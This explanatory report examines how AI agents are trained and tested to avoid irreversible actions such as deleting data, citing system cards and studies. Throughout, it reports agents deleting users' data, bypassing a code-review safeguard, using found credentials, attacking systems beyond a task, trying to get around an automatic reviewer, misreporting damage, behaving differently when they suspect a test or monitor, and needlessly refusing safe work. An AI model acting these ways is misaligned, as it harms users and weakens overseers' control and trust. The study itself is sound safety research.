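The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, treats a model's own mistakes separately from harmful instructions and lists ways to limit the damage from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). The model should control side effects, try to avoid errors of fact and reasoning, express uncertainty, stay within bounds, and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. In the storage example, an agent following these rules might tell the team that the volume looks unused, say that it has not ruled out a yearly archive, and let the team decide.

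OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions leave something out, an agent should fill in the details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An agent can safely choose a name for a new report, but not which volume to delete. Many cases are less clear. An agent that is 90% sure a volume is unused could treat the advice about uncertainty as a reason to ask, or the advice about missing details as a reason to go ahead.

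OpenAI teaches its models the Model Spec by having them work through a large, varied set of examples that apply the spec's principles to realistic situations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of these examples teach what common sense means for an agent, and the aim is for the models' judgement to carry over to new situations. OpenAI also penalises unauthorised actions when they come up in other training tasks.

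OpenAI also uses a more specific rule, a confirmation policy that lists the actions that need a person's approval, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI used to train a single policy into its models. Since the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it has trained them to follow a policy they receive as instructions. This policy combines OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions with rules from the product's developer. OpenAI can then correct a policy without retraining the model, and a developer can require approval before any deletion.

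The change made policies easier to adjust, but it did not make models more likely to ask for confirmation when they should. GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking both scored 0.94 out of 1 on OpenAI's general test of confirmations. Adding a policy also helps less when a model is already careful. OpenAI reported that, in simulated workplace tests, adding one reduced the rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

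### Rewarding an agent for leaving a user's edits alone

OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made while they were working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a form of training for this situation:

1. The agent starts work on a programming task.
2. A "user model", which plays the part of the user, makes edits that conflict with the agent's work.
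3. The agent has to deal with the conflict, for example by working around the edits or by reverting them.
4. If it gets through the whole attempt without reverting the user's edits, it receives a reward.

Over many attempts, the reward makes the agent more likely to leave such edits alone. OpenAI used this method before GPT-5.3-Codex, for the models in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). To check whether it worked, OpenAI built a test, scored from 0 to 1, of how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

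| Model | Avoidance score | Measures that OpenAI describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Training with simulated edits |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Training with simulated edits |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Training with simulated edits, and new instructions in the Codex command-line tool |

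The score rose by 0.22 in total, but these figures don't separate the effect of the training from that of other changes. Of that rise, 0.12 came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also began instructing the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. The previous model had received the same kind of training and gained only 0.01. Each new model was also generally more capable, which may have helped it notice conflicts.

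To separate the effect of the training from that of the instructions, OpenAI would have to test the model with and without the training, and each version with and without the instructions. It has not published such a comparison. The training probably had some effect, since it rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. For the same reason, a high score is weak evidence that the agent would be careful with anything other than a user's edits.

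### When the agent has to undo its own work

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up after itself when it has changed 30 files over several hours and the user has edited five others in that time. Reverting everything would destroy the user's work, but the agent can't protect that work by simply leaving every file alone, because then the task would not be done.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to avoid irreversible mistakes by having it undo its own changes after long sessions while protecting simulated user work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models.

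| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Reverts its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the original test but worse on both of the new measures. It seems to have learned to leave edits alone during ordinary programming, which helped little when the task required removing changes. Another possible explanation is that an agent may lose track of which changes it made during a long session. In that case, rewarding caution would not be enough, and the agent would need a record of what it had done.

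GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was trained on this kind of task, preserved the user's work far more often, although its score on the original test barely changed. GPT-5.5 improved mainly at removing its own changes. It still scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work, which is too low to rely on it without backups.

### Training without cautious prompts

Up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested and released its models with additional instructions that helped them avoid overwriting data. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data without such instructions, because it also wanted them to work more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, and both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required completing the task. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 had the additional instructions in this comparison, so the small drop is not a reliable measure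 of the effect of removing them.

Training has an advantage over instructions in long sessions. Context compaction can remove an instruction, as may have happened in Summer Yue's inbox, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. Instructions, however, are easier to correct and to adapt to a particular company.

OpenAI moved confirmation policies from training into instructions, and moved the rule against overwriting users' work from instructions into training. This division seems sensible because companies disagree about which purchases need approval, while hardly anyone wants an agent to overwrite their work.

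Performance on the overwriting test is also weak evidence of other kinds of care. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched GPT-5.5 on it, but did worse in the simulations of internal coding work described earlier. Training an agent to respect a user's edits would also not prevent the deletion of a home directory, because the agent in that case mistook the folder for its own. OpenAI called the deletion "an honest mistake", according to The Decoder.

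### Why rewards for finishing encourage guessing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "compliance bias" for an agent's incentive to proceed without the information or permission it needs. They trace part of it to training on human ratings. Raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, so a model learns to give them. This training makes a chatbot's text agreeable, and it can do the same to an agent's actions. They base this argument on earlier research on chatbots and did not train any models.

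Common tests of agents create the same incentive. One test that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe checks only whether a database ends up in the right state, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that looks it up. Another limits the number of steps, so an agent that stops to check may run out of steps. They also cite a finding that graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

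A short calculation shows how much risk such scoring encourages. Let *p* be the probability that an action is a mistake. The agent gets 1 point for a correct action, loses *k* points for a mistaken one and gets 0 for holding back. On average, acting is better than holding back when

(1 − p) − kp > 0, which means p < 1/(1 + k).

| Points lost for a mistake (*k*) | The agent should act if the risk of a mistake is below |
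| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

The web graders correspond to the first row, where guessing is always the better choice. A reward that treats a success and a disaster as equal and opposite corresponds to the second, and would teach an agent to delete a volume it thinks is 51% likely to be unused. Some tests have the opposite fault and reward inaction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an analysis of the τ-bench test in which an agent that gave only empty responses scored 38%, more than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

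Developers also advertise how independently their models work. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 as a model that "asks for less guidance" and keeps going until the work is done. These traits are useful when the agent is right about what the user wants, but they make a wrong guess more likely to go unnoticed.

### Holding back is not the same as weighing evidence

An agent can be cautious in the wrong places. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave seven models 120 hazardous scenarios that lacked something the agent needed, and 24 safe ones in which the user had supplied it. In a payroll example, an agent is asked to "give Sarah a bonus" but isn't told which Sarah, how much or why. The researchers tested each model with no special instructions, and again with a written policy on when to pause. The table shows the results for four of the seven models.

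| Model | Hazardous actions stopped | Safe actions completed | Hazardous actions stopped, with the policy | Safe actions completed, with the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 70.8% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 29.2% | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 62.5% |

Without the policy, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped 62% of the hazardous actions but failed to complete 71% of the safe ones. It was no more likely to hold back when something was missing than when it had everything it needed, so its hesitation carried almost no information about the risk. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on the same model, so an agent can be needlessly cautious and still destroy users' data.

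The written policy made GPT-4o and both Claude models in the study treat almost every action as forbidden, even after the user had explicitly approved it. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models improved on both measures. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the result by about 4 percentage points, but GPT-4o's drop from 19 completed actions to one is too large to be chance. All of these models are now old, and their ranking matters less than how they differed in using the policy. Some had learned to apply a rule about caution to the facts of the case, while others reacted to the rule being there, whatever the facts were.

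The PocketOS case and Lin and colleagues' tests suggest that a model can know a rule without following it. Training a model to explain or recite its rules may therefore do little to change its behaviour. The reward has to depend on what the agent does before the irreversible step.

### Teaching an agent to ask

A model can improve at one kind of asking, such as requesting approval, without improving at another, such as requesting missing information. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health. This made its answers more precise when it had enough information, but worse when something might be missing. GPT-5.4 still had perfect scores for confirming purchases and important messages. Recognising that a purchase needs approval is easier than noticing that a fact about a patient is missing, which requires understanding the patient's situation.

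Asking unnecessary questions is also a fault. OpenAI tests for cases where an agent asks permission even though the task is clear and no policy requires it, and classes this as a way of avoiding the task. Without a penalty for asking, an agent could earn a perfect safety score by asking about everything. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest measuring how often an agent that pauses names the specific thing that is missing. "Which Sarah, and how much?" is easier to answer than "Are you sure?" and shows that the agent has found the problem.

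### What a better reward would measure

A reward can teach an agent to weigh evidence only if the agent can't earn as much by following a fixed rule. In the training with simulated edits, an agent could do well by never touching anything a user had written. To prevent such shortcuts, developers could train agents on matched pairs of scenarios, like Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's, in which the command is the same but the right decision differs. For example, an agent might get the same request to delete a storage volume in two scenarios. In one, the access records show that the finance department uses the volume once a year, and in the other they show that nobody uses it.

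The table compares four habits on an equal mix of these two versions. As in the storage example, deleting an unneeded volume scores 10, deleting a needed one scores −40, and asking a person scores −1. Reading the access records scores −0.1 and shows for certain whether the volume is needed.

| What the agent does | Average if only deletion earns a point | Average if only keeping needed data safe earns a point | Average if the reward reflects all gains and losses |
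| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always delete | 1 | 0.5 | −15 |
| Never delete | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ask a person every time | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Read the records, then decide | 0.5 | 1 | 4.9 |

With the first reward, the agent learns to delete everything. The second gives it no reason to prefer checking over doing nothing. Only the third makes reading the records the best choice, and if the records were sometimes unclear, the agent would also learn to ask a person in those cases.

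Developers can use such a reward in a simulation because they decide in advance who needs the data. In real use, they often don't know who needs it, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody does.

Even simulated training can miss rare losses. If people need one volume in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 training cases will include no needed volumes, and the agent would then see only successful deletions. Developers could add more needed volumes, but the agent might then learn to overestimate how often volumes are needed. A better solution is to score each decision by its average result, given the evidence the agent had or could have obtained. In the original storage example, the agent would score 5 for deleting and 8 for asking, whatever turned out to be true in that case, so a lucky deletion would no longer score higher than asking.

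The training cases also have to vary in more than the command. Some should lead the agent to a mistaken belief, for example by using a variable that usually names a temporary folder but sometimes names the home directory. Others should involve missing permission or unclear instructions. In some cases waiting should do more harm than acting, so that the agent does not learn that a pause is always safe. In others the user should actually want the edits reverted.

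An agent may still learn to be careful only where it expects someone to grade it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned during training about how it would be graded, and that this seemed to become slightly more common as training continued. If simulated edits look artificial, a model could learn to protect them but remain careless with real ones. It could also delete real data because it believes it is in a simulation.

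## How can an agent's caution about irreversible actions be tested?

An agent that does nothing will never delete the wrong file, so developers can't measure caution just by counting destroyed files. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for its test of destructive actions. The testers plant a user's edits and data where an agent working on a task could easily overwrite them. The first score measures how often the agent leaves them alone. The second measures how often it does so and also completes the task correctly, so an idle agent would score 0 on it even though it could score 1 on the first.

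| Model | Leaves the user's data alone | Leaves the data alone and completes the task | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same combined score for different reasons. If the scores are shares of attempts, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. But when the models left the data alone, Sol completed the task slightly more often (53% of the time, against 50% for GPT-5.5). The combined score alone doesn't show that a company with good backups might prefer Sol, while one without them should prefer GPT-5.5.

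The last column gives the share of attempts in which the agent did no damage but did not complete the task. In some of these attempts the agent may have made a mistake through lack of skill, while in others it may have been needlessly cautious and stopped when it could safely have continued. The two scores don't distinguish between these cases.

### Does the agent ask when it should?

A second test measures whether models ask for confirmation while using a computer.

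| Model | Financial transactions | Important messages | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

No two models differ by more than 0.02 on any type of action, so the test barely distinguishes them. It may also be too easy. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Even with a confirmation policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4%, although every task had a safe solution.

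Destructive actions were rarer in the same simulations. Without the policy, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, it was 0.0% for both, and for Terra and Luna as well. The policy seems to help, but since all four models scored zero with it, those results can't show which model is most careful.

Testers also have to record what an agent does after it asks for permission. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked systems outside the task. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask the user first 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. If testers had recorded only whether Astra asked, they would have counted some of those attacks as careful behaviour.

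### Replaying real work

Invented tasks may differ from the work people actually give an agent. OpenAI addresses this with deployment simulation, which starts from real sessions:

1. OpenAI takes a past session in which an employee used a coding agent, and keeps everything up to the agent's last turn.
2. Each model in the comparison continues from that point.
3. When the model uses a tool, another language model supplies the result, with the help of a reconstructed copy of the files. The agent can therefore delete things without destroying real data.
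4. An automated monitor reads the agent's reasoning and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a wider harmful plan, and OpenAI has not observed these models taking any. Anthropic also tested one of its models for destructive actions, using a synthetic system built for the purpose and resampling real earlier sessions.

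This method found more serious misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI also saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use, which is good evidence that the method can detect when behaviour gets worse. It is less reliable for estimating exact rates. In a check on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, simulated and real rates of misbehaviour typically differed by a factor of 1.5.

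OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at level 3 or above (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. Because there were so few flags, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, even if chance is the only source of error. Astra's rate is still roughly one in 1,600 tasks, so a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six serious incidents daily.

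These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often agents take destructive actions. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, because the user wanted an emergency change made quickly. Flags for searching for credentials became more common with Astra, although total flags fell. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also found and used a credential.

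The monitor may also miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, since OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to reveal it in its reasoning. Hypothetically, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear. The problem is probably smaller for deletions, because OpenAI reports that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning.

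### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test may be more or less careful than it would be in real work. In the deployment simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

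The problem was worse in invented scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Researchers can also look for unstated suspicion in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, internal signs of suspicion appeared to influence something it chose to do, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

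If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, the results can understate its error rate in real work. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 40% of runs and wrongly deletes data in 1% of those runs and 5% of the others. The measured error rate would be 3.4%, but in real work, where the agent rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 5%. If the agent were more careless when it suspected a test, the measured rate would be too high.

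To test whether an agent's caution changes when it suspects a test, researchers could give it pairs of tasks that are identical except that one of each pair contains signs of a test, such as obviously fake names. This is better than comparing the runs where the agent is suspicious with the rest, because a strange-looking task may both arouse suspicion and be harder to do safely.

### Changing tests and short sessions

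Scores from different reports are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an avoidance score of 0.90 when it released that model and 0.88 in the comparison with GPT-5.6. Another OpenAI test measures how often an agent tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has just blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs in the first version of the test and in 7.3% after a small update later the same month. Differences of this size between two reports may not reflect any difference between the models.

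The same applies to deployment simulation. Sol did worse than GPT-5.5, and Astra did better than Sol, but the two results don't show whether Astra is safer than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI changed the tasks and increased the number of misbehaviour categories from six to eleven between the GPT-5.6 and Astra comparisons.

A single score can also hide changes in opposite directions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than the company's previously released models. But it was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, and slightly more likely to bypass human approval. Such an agent might obey a rule against deleting a volume, but delete it if a message falsely says the owner has agreed.

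Most tests are also shorter than real work. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit covers very long tasks and several agents working together relatively thinly. In 28 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent's software had dropped the user's instructions from a long session, a fault that a short test would never reveal.

OpenAI's tests of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, show that risk can grow with the length of a session. In each test, the agent had to complete a final task after five or ten related ones, and what it was allowed to do often changed along the way without anyone saying so. The share of samples that included an action beyond the agent's task was 8.6% with five earlier tasks and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI classed the violations as moderate and found none that caused serious exposure or loss.

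Testers should also measure the damage directly instead of relying on the agent's report. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted after misusing files, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. Searching the log for deletion commands can also miss deletions, because an agent can delete a file in many ways, including from inside a program it has written. Comparing the files before and after the task would reveal the loss however the file was deleted.

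### When one rule is always right

Most of these tests don't vary the evidence. In OpenAI's destructive-actions test, the user's edits are always worth keeping, so an agent can avoid every error by never overwriting them. The test shows whether an agent follows a sensible rule, but not whether it can recognise when the evidence justifies an exception.

Two of OpenAI's tests of dots come closer. In the first, the agent's permissions or task changed partway through, and it responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change of permission was explicit. The other four cases were partly ambiguous. In the second, notifications encouraged the agent to draw unsupported conclusions, and it made no serious error in 151 tasks. That result is compatible with a true serious error rate of up to about 2%. But if every notification in the test was misleading, an agent that ignored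 all notifications would also get a perfect score, and it would ignore real warnings too.

Changing one fact in a test can greatly change the result. The UK AI Security Institute ran its cybersecurity simulations in two versions. Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Either version alone would have given a misleading picture of how well Astra respects limits.

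OpenAI has also varied authorisation in a test of the automatic reviewer that approves or blocks an agent's commands. It edited records of real work so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the user's sentence permitting it. It then measured how many of these actions the reviewer blocked, and how often it blocked requests in 5,000 unedited records. The reviewer did somewhat worse when the authorisation was ambiguous. This approach measures both failures to block and unnecessary blocks, although the reviewer may have been right to block some of the unedited requests.

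Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's scenarios similarly vary whether the agent has the information it needs, and Lin and colleagues removed a decisive record. These tests mostly compare having enough evidence with not having enough, so they can't show how much evidence an agent requires, or whether it requires more when the harm would be permanent.

### A design that varies the evidence

The proposed design below varies four things at once in the storage example: the strength of the evidence, whether the deletion can be undone, how much harm a delay would do, and whether anyone is available to answer a question.

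In a simulated company, people still need 10% of the volumes that look unused. For each volume, the agent finds up to two independent notes in which team leaders answer yes or no to whether the work that used it is over. A yes is three times as likely if the volume is abandoned as if someone needs it, and a no is three times as likely if someone needs it. The chance that someone needs the volume therefore ranges from 1.2% after two yes notes to 50% after two no notes.

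As before, deletion saves 10, and losing a needed volume costs 50. If there is a backup, a wrong deletion costs only 15: 10 to resume paying rent and 5 to restore the data. The agent may be able to ask the volume's owner, who always knows the answer. Asking costs 1, or 3 when the delay is more expensive. The table gives the choice with the best average result.

| Situation | Two yes notes (1.2%) | One yes note (3.6%) | No notes (10%) | One no note (25%) | Two no notes (50%) |
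| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No backup, asking costs 1 | Delete | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| No backup, asking costs 3 | Delete | Delete | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| No backup, nobody to ask | Delete | Delete | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| Backup, asking costs 1 | Delete | Delete | Delete | Ask | Ask |
| Backup, asking costs 3 | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete |

The testers would run each of the 25 combinations many times and find the point in each row where the agent switches from deleting to asking or keeping. With 40 runs per combination, or 1,000 in all, an observed deletion rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The testers could locate the switching point more precisely by adding more notes, or notes of different reliability.

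The pattern of choices would also show what kind of mistake an agent makes. An agent that switches at the same column in every row is ignoring the stakes, while one whose choices vary between rows but never within a row is ignoring the evidence. An agent that switches one column too late in every row may weigh both correctly but start with too low an estimate of how often people need old volumes.

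If testers counted only wrongful deletions, an agent that always asks, and keeps the volume when nobody can answer, would get a perfect score. Yet it would make the best choice in only 11 of the 25 combinations. An agent that always deletes would do so in 14, so it would look better by that count, although its mistakes are much worse. The testers should therefore also measure how far each choice falls short of the best one. The average shortfall per decision is 1.6 for always asking and 3.0 for always deleting. Most of the shortfall from always asking comes from the third row, where nobody can answer and the agent keeps volumes it should delete.

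The test would be fair only if the agent could work out the relevant facts from records of how often people had needed similar volumes, how reliable earlier notes had been and what problems past delays had caused. If the testers stated the probabilities, they would learn whether the agent can do arithmetic, but not whether it looks for the evidence.

Testers should also vary the scenario, because an agent could learn to look for two notes about a storage volume without becoming more careful with payments or medical records. They could take the settings from real sessions, as in deployment simulation, to give the agent fewer reasons to suspect a test.

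### Playing out both choices

The figures in that table depend on how much harm a deletion or a delay does, and in a complicated system the testers may not know this in advance. A deleted settings file might do nothing, or it might stop a monthly report that three departments use. In a simulation, researchers can find out by trying both choices from the same starting point. This method is also a proposal, and would work as follows:

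1. Just before the agent acts, the software saves a snapshot of the simulated company and of everything the agent has seen.
2. In one copy, the deletion goes ahead. In the other, the software blocks it and the volume stays.
3. Both copies run through the following year with the same planned events. If an accountant looks for the archive in January in one copy, the accountant also looks for it in the other.
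4. The researchers compare the final results, including lost data, missed work, storage bills and time spent on repairs.

Doctors who withdraw life support see only one of these outcomes. The simulation shows both for every decision, including those in which the agent held back. If the agent keeps 300 volumes, 270 of which it could have deleted without harm, the researchers can count the 270 missed savings as well as the 30 losses it prevented.

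If the testers have decided in advance who needs each volume, they know which deletions are wrong. Playing out both choices can also reveal consequences they did not plan. A colleague might rebuild the data in an hour, or the agent might notice the mistake and restore a backup. Other agents might also respond to the missing data in ways that make the damage worse.

Language models would play many of the people in such a simulation, so two runs from the same snapshot could differ by chance. The researchers would have to repeat both choices several times and compare the averages. For instance, harm in two of ten runs with deletion and none of ten without it could easily be a coincidence.

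Testers should also score each decision by its average result, as in the training proposed earlier. With two yes notes and no backup, deletion is the best choice, even though it will destroy needed data in about one in 82 cases. The replays can improve the estimates of the gains and losses used to calculate that average.

Snapshots of files are already practical. Zhong and colleagues report that YoloFS can keep hundreds of them with little effect on speed. But a snapshot can't include a customer's bank or a supplier's warehouse, so researchers testing an agent have to simulate anything outside the company. Their estimates of harm will be least reliable where an action affects outsiders, and those effects are often the hardest to undo.
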